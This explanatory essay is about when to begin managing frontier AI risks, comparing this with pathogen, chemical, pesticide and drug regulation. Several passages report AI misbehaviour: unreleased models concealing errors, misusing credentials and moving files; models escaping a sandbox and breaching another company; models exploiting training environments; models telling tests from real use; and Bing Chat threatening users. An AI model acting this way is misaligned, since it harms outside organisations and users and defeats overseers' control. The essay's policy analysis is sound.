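# When to begin managing the risks of an AI system, compared with practice in other technologies

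## What it means for risk management to begin

Risk management is the repeated work of identifying, analysing, judging and reducing risks, and of deciding who is responsible for them. Banks, hospitals and airlines do it, and so do developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. People disagree about whether developers should start when they plan a model, when training begins, when staff get access, when the public does, or after someone has been harmed. Part of the disagreement is only about wording, because people use "begin" in several senses. Many also think of a model's life as starting at its release, although by then it has existed, and often acted, for some time.

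### The steps of risk management

A common reference is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Safety engineers use a narrower definition, the probability and severity of harm, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prioritises for frontier AI. ISO notes that ISO 31000 is guidance and cannot be used for certification, so a developer that says it follows the standard cannot be certified to it.

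The process in the standard begins with setting the scope and criteria, then moves through risk assessment (identifying, analysing and evaluating risks) to treatment and then monitoring. Consultation and record-keeping continue throughout. Other standards are broadly similar. *A Comparative Review of Risk Management Standards* (Raz and Hillson, 2005) compared nine of them, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws from that review five steps that most industries share: planning, identification, analysis (which includes evaluation), treatment, and control and monitoring.

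Suppose a school wants to take a class of twelve-year-olds canoeing.

- **Planning.** The school decides who is in charge and what it will not accept. Wet clothes are fine; a real chance of a drowning is not. That limit is its risk tolerance.
- **Identification.** The NSW Government's *Chapter 5*, a guide for public agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, reduces this step to a plain question: "What can happen and why?" A canoe may capsize, or a child may wander off at lunch.
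- **Analysis.** The teachers estimate how likely each event is and how bad it would be. They also ask what already protects the children, and what happens if that protection fails. Life jackets help, unless the straps are loose.
- **Evaluation.** They compare the result with the limit they set at the start.
- **Treatment.** They choose a slower stretch of river and hire another instructor, then estimate the risk that remains. They could also accept the risk, share it through insurance, or drop the trip.
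- **Monitoring.** Somebody checks the river level that morning and counts heads all day. After a near miss, the school changes its plan for next year.

The order matters because evaluation needs a limit to compare against. A school that measured the danger before choosing its limit would be tempted to tolerate whatever it found, and so would an AI developer. A developer that runs hacking tests on a finished model has done some analysis, but it may never have done the planning: setting a risk tolerance, naming the person who answers for each risk, and choosing measurable signs of danger (key risk indicators) and of working safeguards (key control indicators).

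The steps also repeat. In the 2018 edition, ISO put more emphasis on repetition because new experience can require revision at any stage. The NSW Government lists events that should restart the process, including the start of a project, newly released data and a change in the law. The question of when risk management begins is therefore about the first round of a process that continues for as long as the activity does. Large companies usually manage all their risks through a single repeating process, called enterprise risk management (ERM).

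### The stages of a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages that often overlap: data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates. For questions of timing, it helps to treat planning, testing and internal use as separate stages too.

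**Planning and small experiments.** The developer decides how much computing power ("compute") to use, gathers and filters data, and trains small trial models. The large model does not exist yet, so nobody can misuse it, but careless data collection can already infringe people's privacy or copyright. The developer can only forecast what the large model will be like, based on experience with earlier models and on scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it.

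During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What it learns is stored as weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, possibly before the developer has added any safeguards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gave this as a reason to assess risk before development as well as before deployment, since a dangerous model can do harm if it is leaked or stolen. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but those versions lack the skills that later training will add.

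In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or code that passes a check. Models that learn to carry out long tasks need tools to practise with, and those tools let them affect things outside themselves. Campos and colleagues warned in 2025 that a loss of control could occur during training. Milder incidents did occur the following year, including those reported that September in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, adds that these arose in training and evaluation, where unreleased models concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

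A worse case had come to light in July. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broken into at least one other company's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) names the victim as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign group traces the problem back two more months, to models in training that had learned to exploit their training environment.

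**Testing.** Developers measure what the model can do and hire people to attack it in search of flaws (red-teaming). They alternate between testing and further training. Most of what anyone knows about a model before people use it comes from testing, but testing also carries some danger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have revealed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

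**Internal use** begins when the developer's own staff start using the model in their work. The model can now damage the company's code and data, and anything else it can reach over a network. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about how they decide on release. Internal use also provides information that tests did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company suspended access and wrote new tests.

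**Release** greatly increases the number of people at risk, which now includes users and people who have never used the model, such as the target of a fraudulent message written with it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but once a developer publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall them.

In later updates, the developer retrains parts of the model and connects it to new tools and databases. By this time the developer has evidence of how people actually use the model, but the older tests were run on an earlier version.

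Knowledge and exposure both grow along this sequence, and exposure is well above zero before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's separate safeguards for three stages: containment in sandboxes during research, tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once outsiders have access.

### Three questions about the starting point

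A teacher planning a school trip to a river starts thinking about its dangers the day they choose the river. A regulation may require the school to write a risk assessment before any child boards the bus, and the head may have to sign a form before the trip can go ahead. These three dates are different but compatible. In arguments about AI, people often treat the equivalent dates as one.

A developer can start managing risks on a hunch, without waiting for an outside trigger. Campos and colleagues place most of the work in the planning phase, before the final training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI sets a later point, saying that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation.

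A legal duty to manage risks needs a trigger that outsiders can verify, such as an amount of training compute. A company's own rules can start to apply at a different point. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework for what it regards as the gravest risks, and it has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal compute thresholds. A model below such a threshold could therefore fall outside the legal duty and still be subject to OpenAI's own rules.

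*When should an authority have to give permission?* This is the most demanding of the three, because somebody outside the company must examine the evidence and be able to refuse. Notifying an authority is not the same as getting its permission. The UK government document of 2023 suggested that companies notify authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, and again before deployment, after adding safeguards and reassessing the remaining risk. A company could do both and still go ahead without an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, working from evidence published before December 2025, found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. OpenAI was applying its own standard when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, a decision covered in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

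Someone can consistently want developers to start managing risks at the planning stage, legal duties to apply only above a certain size of training run, and no licensing at all. So an argument against permits for training runs doesn't count against early risk work. A buyer judging a developer should also keep these questions separate, since a company can meet every legal duty on time and still have started managing risks late.

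### Why "before release" is not the same as "early"

A requirement to assess a model's risks before release sets a deadline, which a developer can meet by finishing the assessment the evening before launch, after months of training, storing the weights on its servers, and letting staff use the model on live systems. Every incident described above happened before the model's release or away from any public product, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the company whose systems the models entered.

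Whether risk management begins early depends on which decisions are still open. Before training, a developer can change the data, the size of the model, the security of the building and the skills that training rewards. Once the model exists, the developer can add filters, limit access, retrain the model or withhold it. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a late check is useful but limited. It kept the model from the public, but the company still had to keep the model it had already built safe.

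A check before release is still needed, because exposure grows most at release and the evidence is better then than at any earlier stage. A developer needs a way to manage risk at each stage, including release.

### Why AI makes the question hard

The school can inspect the river beforehand. An aircraft maker can likewise examine an aircraft before it poses safety risks, which Campos and colleagues observe emerge once it starts flying. An AI developer has to assess a system that can do harm while it is still being built, and whose abilities are partly unknown until it exists. Scaling laws predict broad trends well enough to plan by, but they are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which sometimes appear without warning.

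Measurement does not settle the matter at once either. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model did meet that level, the first of its models to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The gap arises partly because some models can tell a test from real use, and partly because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will.

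Planning normally starts from a product's intended use, which is easy to state for a canoe but not for a frontier model. The skill that lets a model write ordinary software also lets it write malware, and companies in every sector build products on it that the developer never sees. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want planning to cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but they find the methods for doing so immature. Many harms also appear only once other firms have built the model into their own applications. Assessors must guess at these uses during planning, because if they wait to observe them, the harm will already have happened.

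Finally, a model's abilities keep changing after release, sometimes without further training. Better prompts, new tools, and "scaffolding" (software around the model that helps it plan and act) can all raise them without changing the weights. The UK government's 2023 document proposed a fresh assessment when a developer fine-tunes a model or gives it new tools. That covers changes the developer makes, but customers can also add scaffolding, and the developer may not hear of it.

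This makes the planning step harder. Existing standards call for an organisation to set its objectives at the outset and revise them continually, and Ziosi and colleagues do not settle when a frontier developer can be confident it knows enough to set them. A developer that waits for that confidence may finish the model before it has set a risk tolerance. If it instead sets the tolerance at the start, it will be working from forecasts and should expect to revise its tests and safeguards several times before the model is done.

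## The precautionary and adaptive arguments about timing

The choice between setting limits from forecasts and waiting until the model exists is one case of a wider problem called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British historian of science David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

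People who favour a precautionary approach act against a possible serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. Those who favour an adaptive approach start with limited measures and change them in planned stages as evidence arrives. Much of the dispute is about which steps nobody can undo and where the evidence will come from.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Technologies become hard to change because people come to depend on them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. By the time the harms appear, some firms and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are. If a thousand companies have built products on an AI model, its developer may break some of those products by removing a dangerous capability.

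Taken literally, the dilemma implies that no technology can be controlled well, but the same article argues that experience refutes this. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, but they did catch up, partly because new engines still emit substances that chemists understand. The article finds risks harder to manage when their causes are newly discovered, when they depend heavily on how people respond, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. All three apply to frontier models to some degree. Some of their risks are still familiar, such as password theft, which companies already know a good deal about preventing. The article counts catching up later as a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

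Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's remedy gets less attention than his dilemma. Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep several options open, and to favour many small units over a few very large ones. By that standard, offering a model only through the developer's servers is better than publishing its weights.

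### The precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also invokes the precautionary principle.

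The Rio wording is quite modest. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage, and only to measures that are worth their cost. It removes one excuse for delay, but a government can still decline to act because a measure is too expensive or would not work. It also does not require anyone to prove that a technology is safe.

Stronger versions do put that burden on the innovator. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, asks policymakers to define which AI systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. It argues that tests before deployment come too late to prevent a leak or theft, and that they miss some problems. Fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from a model that passed its tests, in some cases for about $200. These are good reasons to start work before training, but they don't show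 that a developer could give a meaningful guarantee about a model that does not exist yet. A rule demanding one might amount to a ban.

### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave economists a more exact reason for caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) summarise the result, which they call the irreversibility effect, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. An investor who may learn more later has a reason to delay an irreversible investment with uncertain benefits, even if waiting has drawbacks.

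Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights this year or next, and nobody could withdraw them once published. In this example, with invented figures, publishing now brings a benefit of 1 this year. From next year, the published model brings either a benefit of 6 or a loss of 4, with equal chances.

If the developer will know no more next year than it does today, it should publish now, because publishing now is worth 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 on average and publishing next year is worth only 1. If research during the year will reveal which case is true, the developer should wait. It can then withhold the weights and publish them only if the news is good, which is worth half of 6, or 3.

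The research raises the value of waiting from 1 to 3. Economists call this gain of 2 the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it equals the chance of bad news (0.5) multiplied by the loss avoided (4).

Irreversible steps can still be worth taking. If publishing brought a benefit of 3 this year, publishing immediately would be worth 4, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher making the same point, and add that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning will always be too inclined to go ahead.

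The argument weakens, or turns round, in several situations.

The developer in the example learned from research it could do without publishing anything. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out what is there. If taking a step is the only way to learn about it, the chance to learn is a reason to take at least part of it. How much to take depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few wells may be enough.

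Money spent on safeguards may be as hard to recover as a published model is to withdraw. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites Charles Kolstad's example of a society that invests in pollution control, learns that the damage is low, and is left with the equipment. In such cases, the prospect of learning more favours delaying the safeguard. This is one reason why people who want to postpone an AI model's release and people who want to postpone regulation can both appeal to the value of waiting.

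Gollier and colleagues studied substances such as carbon dioxide, whose damage depends on the total that has built up. They compared two societies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects its scientists to learn more before the next period, and asked whether that society should use less of the substance now.

The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much a society uses today. Better science will let the society match its later use to the true danger, so it can expect to be better off and has less need to save against trouble. But the findings may also be extreme, and a society that wants protection against a bad surprise will cut back today. For small risks, for risks with two possible outcomes, and for one standard family of preferences, Gollier and colleagues prove that the second effect is larger only if P > 2A. Here A is absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′,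 and P is absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, where v is the utility of consumption. Roughly, A measures how much people dislike a gamble, and P measures how much extra they save when the future becomes riskier.

With constant relative risk aversion γ, a common assumption, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, expecting better information cuts present use from 10 to 4, and to below 2 if nobody can remove what has accumulated. With γ = 2 and no such constraint, expecting better information raises present use. The comparison covers only the effect of expecting to learn, and a society may have good reason to cut back under either value of γ because the danger is large.

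Narain and colleagues reply that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds fairly widely, including whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The disagreement is technical, but it means that neither side can settle the question by arguing that we will know more later.

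For AI, the economic case for caution is strongest when a step is hard to undo, researchers can study its dangers without taking that step, and the safeguard is easy to drop. Withholding a model's weights while testers measure its hacking skills fits these conditions well. The case is weak for an expensive, permanent restriction if the harm it is meant to prevent can only be studied in ordinary use.

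### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. In its model, every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually lead to a disaster, which arrives at rate λ per year. When the disaster arrives, each sector using the technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and it suffers damage that grows with the technology's capability.

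Each year without a disaster slightly lowers μ, the probability that the technology is dangerous. μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which disaster would strike if the technology were dangerous. A sector should switch to the technology once its immediate gain exceeds μλη times the long-run loss from being stuck with it, where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow as μ falls.

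Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. On these figures, the probability of disaster would fall from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

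In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. This result depends on the damages being large. When the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster.

Companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors while leaving other sectors free to decide whether to adopt it.

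They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and the model concerns use across an economy, so it does not cover accidents during training. It also assumes that society learns at the same speed regardless of how much it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society discovers harms only through use.

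Another invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 each period. On average society loses 0.2 per period, so without any learning it should not adopt AI. But if one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and society can stop if it is, the second period is worth 0.6 on average. This outweighs the 0.2 lost in the first period, unless people care very little about the future. Gans finds that when nobody can reverse adoption, the best initial level of adoption falls as harm becomes more likely, eventually reaching zero.

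AI developers learn about a model's risks both by testing it and by seeing it used. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill in a sandbox, but they can't learn much there about its effect on schoolchildren over several years. Small trials, such as OpenAI's internal trial of its long-horizon model, are often a good compromise between sandbox testing and wide release.

### Objections to acting early

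The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution carries risks of its own. A rule that delays a drug may prevent side effects, but it also leaves people untreated. If the precautionary principle forbids every step that might do serious harm, it forbids the regulation too, and so gives no guidance. In AI, a delay that keeps a model from attackers can also keep it from engineers who would have used it to find and fix the weaknesses those attackers would exploit.

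This is a serious objection to any rule that demands proof of safety. It applies much less to the Rio version, which already requires measures to be cost-effective, and Sunstein accepts that weak versions of the principle are sensible. Policymakers should therefore count the harms on both sides, including those of delay.

Early rules may also be bad and hard to remove. Legislators who don't yet understand the technology may pick the wrong target, and then companies build compliance departments around it and officials acquire an interest in keeping it. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to regulation as well. Training compute may be an example of a wrong target, since it is a convenient trigger for rules but can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Gollier and Treich mention in *Precautionary principle* that people can also misuse the principle for demagogy or protectionism.

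Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to relying on precaution at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue for resilience, meaning work done now that limits the damage when something goes wrong and helps society recover. They would put many of the defences outside the model. Better email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person, an open model or a closed one wrote them. A policy that tries to restrict dangerous capabilities to a few organisations may fail completely as soon as one of them makes a mistake.

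Resilience is useful under very different forecasts. It also takes time to build, which is a reason to start early, though on different work. Its weakness is that it relies on society being able to absorb the first failures. That is reasonable for most fraud, but not for an engineered pandemic, and it would not help a company that a model had already broken into. I would not expect a sensible government to choose only one of the two approaches.

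### Adapting as evidence arrives

An adaptive approach treats the first set of measures as provisional. Whoever sets them also decides when to review them, what evidence will count, and which changes should follow, because without those details a promise to "keep the rules under review" does not commit anyone to act.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a simple version in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers have different beliefs about how risky their systems are, and a regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

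Planned reviews may lead to tighter safeguards as well as looser ones. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best tax on using the new technology eventually falls to zero only if λ, which sets the speed of learning, exceeds the technology's growth rate. If capabilities grow faster than λ, the tax keeps rising even though no disaster has happened. A developer whose models improve every few months should therefore expect to tighten its safeguards after some reviews.

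Holden Karnofsky described another form of planned revision in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance that if a model has a particular dangerous capability, it will delay deployment or further development until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure users cannot easily get that help from it.

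People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still commit in advance to what they will do if it does. Sceptics expect the commitment to be only a small burden, and those who are worried get a safeguard without first having to convince the sceptics.

An if-then commitment works only if somebody notices when its condition is met. Tests before deployment can miss a capability, and a company under commercial pressure may interpret a borderline result generously or rewrite the commitment. The safeguards must also be ready in time. If securing a model's weights against theft takes a year, a developer that starts only after a test detects the dangerous capability will spend that year holding a model it cannot protect. The developer can put off completing a safeguard until the condition is met, but must begin the slow parts earlier.

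### Waiting for evidence

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers. AI changes so quickly that an early response may entrench ineffective policies, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report presents California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as a partial way out. Under the act, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies get powers to check what they say.

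Others have wanted to wait for more evidence before passing binding rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. Members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Events have weakened this position, at least for hacking, as Singer and colleagues report that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

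Casper and colleagues' main reply is that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on its causes. Researchers can also measure some harms, such as openly offensive statements, more easily than others, such as subtle bias in how a model describes people. A long run without accidents can mislead too, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

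Financial interests matter too, because many AI researchers work for, or have taken funding from, the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. They compare such calls with the tobacco industry's demands for more research in the 1960s. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but tobacco and fossil fuels are cases where the danger proved real. Judging how often early alarms are right also requires counting the false ones, as other researchers have tried to do.

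This objection does not undermine their practical proposal. They distinguish rules about *what* a developer may do from rules about *how* it does it. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a poor reason to postpone duties to register large models, assess their risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers, because these duties produce the missing evidence. Without them, a company may have a reason to avoid writing down its concerns, because a court could later use the document against it.

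Registration, reporting and outside assessment all impose some burden. Casper and colleagues call the burden of extra paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks, which is plausible for registration but less so for a full outside assessment. Still, it is much easier to repeal a mistaken reporting duty than to reverse a mistaken release.

### A worked comparison of costs

An invented example helps to show how these arguments trade off. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a planned model will prove dangerous. The developer has three options:

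- **Act now.** It builds full safeguards at a cost of 10, and they prevent the harm.
- **Wait.** It spends nothing unless the danger appears, and then adds the safeguards at a cost of 40.
- **Prepare.** It spends 2 now, perhaps on a design that leaves room for safeguards, which cuts the cost of adding them later to 15.

Let H be the harm done before anyone notices the danger. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (40 + H), or 8 + 0.2H. The expected cost of preparing is 2 + 0.2 × (15 + H), or 5 + 0.2H. Acting now costs 10 whatever happens.

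| Harm before the danger is noticed (H) | Act now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 25 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 | 25 |

Preparing beats waiting by 3 at every level of harm, H, and acting now beats preparing once H exceeds 25. Preparing, the adaptive option, is therefore best if the early harm would be small and the developer could repair it. If the model might do great damage before anyone notices, the developer should pay for the full safeguards now, even though there is an 80% chance they will prove unnecessary.

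This result depends on several assumptions. One is that early safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half of the harm, H would have to reach 50, rather than 25, before acting now became cheaper than preparing, even ignoring the cost of later repairs. Another is that the preparation suits the danger that appears. If it might be useless, leaving the later cost at 40, it needs at least a 40% chance of being useful to justify its cost of 2. Preparation could also do more than the example assumes. If it included monitoring that caught the danger sooner and halved H, preparing would remain the cheapest option until H reached 50.

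The loss of 10 from acting early must cover everything given up by doing so, including benefits lost because a model arrives later or does less. This figure should therefore account for Sunstein's objection. The calculation also puts all losses in the same units, which is hard to defend if H includes deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, which would include the 20% used here, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Even if they are right, the developer can still ask which probabilities would change its decision. Preparing beats waiting whenever the chance of danger is above 8%. Acting now beats preparing only if H exceeds 65 when the chance is 10%, or 5 when it is 40%. Two people who put the chance at 10% and 40% can therefore agree that doing nothing is wrong and still disagree about whether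 to build the full safeguards.

Suppose the developer thinks the true chance is either 5% or 35%, and that the two are equally likely. The average is still 20%, so its decision stays the same if it cares only about average cost and will learn nothing more before it must choose. But some people dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and Gollier and Treich list it among the possible grounds for precaution. A developer that planned entirely for the 35% case would act now once H exceeded about 8.

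The uncertainty also matters if the developer can reduce it. With H = 40 and a flat 20% chance, acting now has the lowest expected cost, at 10. But if a quick study could reveal the true chance before any harm occurred, the developer would wait in the 5% case, at an expected cost of 4, and act in the 35% case, at a cost of 10. The average is 7, so the study is worth up to 3. It is worth nothing if the results arrive after the developer has had to choose.

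## When risk management begins in other technologies

Regulators of older technologies also had to choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting for more, and few waited until a product went on sale. An American laboratory must register before it holds a sample of Ebola virus, and a drug company must send the regulator data from animal tests before it gives a new compound to volunteers. Ordinary software is the main exception, and AI developers came out of the software industry.

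In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) searched several of these fields for precedents for regulating AI systems that a company uses only internally. They found that where a company could use a dangerous new product before selling it, a government agency usually oversaw that use through permits or licences. They found this partly because they concentrated on cases where an agency did oversee early use. So although the review is good evidence that duties that begin before sale can work in practice, it is weak evidence that they are the norm.

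### Before anyone holds it: pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents and toxins", such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, that could severely threaten public health. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), prohibits anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services, unless an exemption applies. The rule applies whether or not the laboratory intends to sell anything.

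The laboratory must name a Responsible Official. The Attorney General then carries out a security risk assessment of that person, the organisation and whoever owns or controls it. At public universities and government bodies, only the Responsible Official is assessed. The department may also inspect the building or ask for the laboratory's security, biosafety and incident response plans. A certificate lasts at most three years. It covers specific agents, specific activities and one location, and the laboratory needs approval before it changes any of them.

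Congress made possession of dangerous biological agents a trigger for regulation in two steps. In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail, and a law passed the next year led to rules on transfers of such agents. A laboratory that already held anthrax and did not transfer it still had no duty to register. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession.

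It makes sense to start regulating dangerous pathogens when someone possesses them, because they are easy to steal and can multiply after they escape. But these rules can't prevent every attack. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who worked with anthrax legitimately. A list of regulated pathogens also covers only known dangers.

### First exposure: chemicals, pesticides and drugs

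In the United States, commercial manufacture is the main trigger for managing the risks of most new chemicals. eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification* requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacture begins. The company must send the health and environmental data it holds and describe any other data it could reasonably find. It generally does not have to run new tests first, so a company that has done little testing has little data to send.

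A lighter duty can apply earlier, during research. A company may make small quantities of a substance for research without notifying the EPA if a technically qualified person supervises the work. The company must first review what it already knows about the substance's health risks and warn the staff and outside researchers who will handle it. Stix and colleagues describe this duty as a health risk assessment before non-commercial research, but the regulation exempts non-commercial research altogether.

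Even that review is unnecessary if the work stays inside laboratories whose staff handle the substance as though its toxicity were unknown. Good containment can therefore replace an assessment, though under EPA guidance the company must prove that it qualifies for the research exemption.

Between research and full production, a company can apply to the EPA to supply a limited amount of a new chemical to a limited number of customers. It must show that this test marketing poses no unreasonable risk, and state the largest quantity it will make and the largest number of people it will expose. The EPA decides within 45 days and may add restrictions.

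Regulators are stricter with pesticides because these products are meant to kill living things and are spread outdoors. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, a developer generally needs an experimental use permit before testing an unregistered pesticide in the field. The developer must submit its earlier toxicity results and a plan that lists the sites, dates, quantities and people involved.

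Laboratory and greenhouse tests of pesticides usually need no permit, and neither do small trials on up to 10 acres of land or one acre of water. Under the text of the rule, reproduced by FindLaw, this exemption applies only if the tester expects no benefit from the pest control. Any food crop must also be destroyed or fed only to experimental animals, unless regulators have already set a residue limit or decided that none is needed.

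Two exceptions show what the acreage limits are for. Testing a disinfectant in two swimming pools requires a permit despite the tiny area, because people swim in the water. Developers must also notify the EPA before certain small field tests of genetically altered or non-native microbes, and the EPA then decides whether a permit is necessary. The manual's reason is that microbes can multiply in the environment. A ten-acre limit is therefore not useful for them, as it would be for a powder.

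For drugs, the trigger is the first human trial. The drug rules in the eCFR bar a company from starting one until its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in effect. The application must include the animal or laboratory studies that led the company to conclude that the trial was reasonably safe, and identify the people who reached that conclusion. A review board must also approve the study. FDA's *new drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* explains that studies may begin 30 days after the company gives notice. The agency can stop a study with a clinical hold, but the company does not need the agency's written approval to begin.

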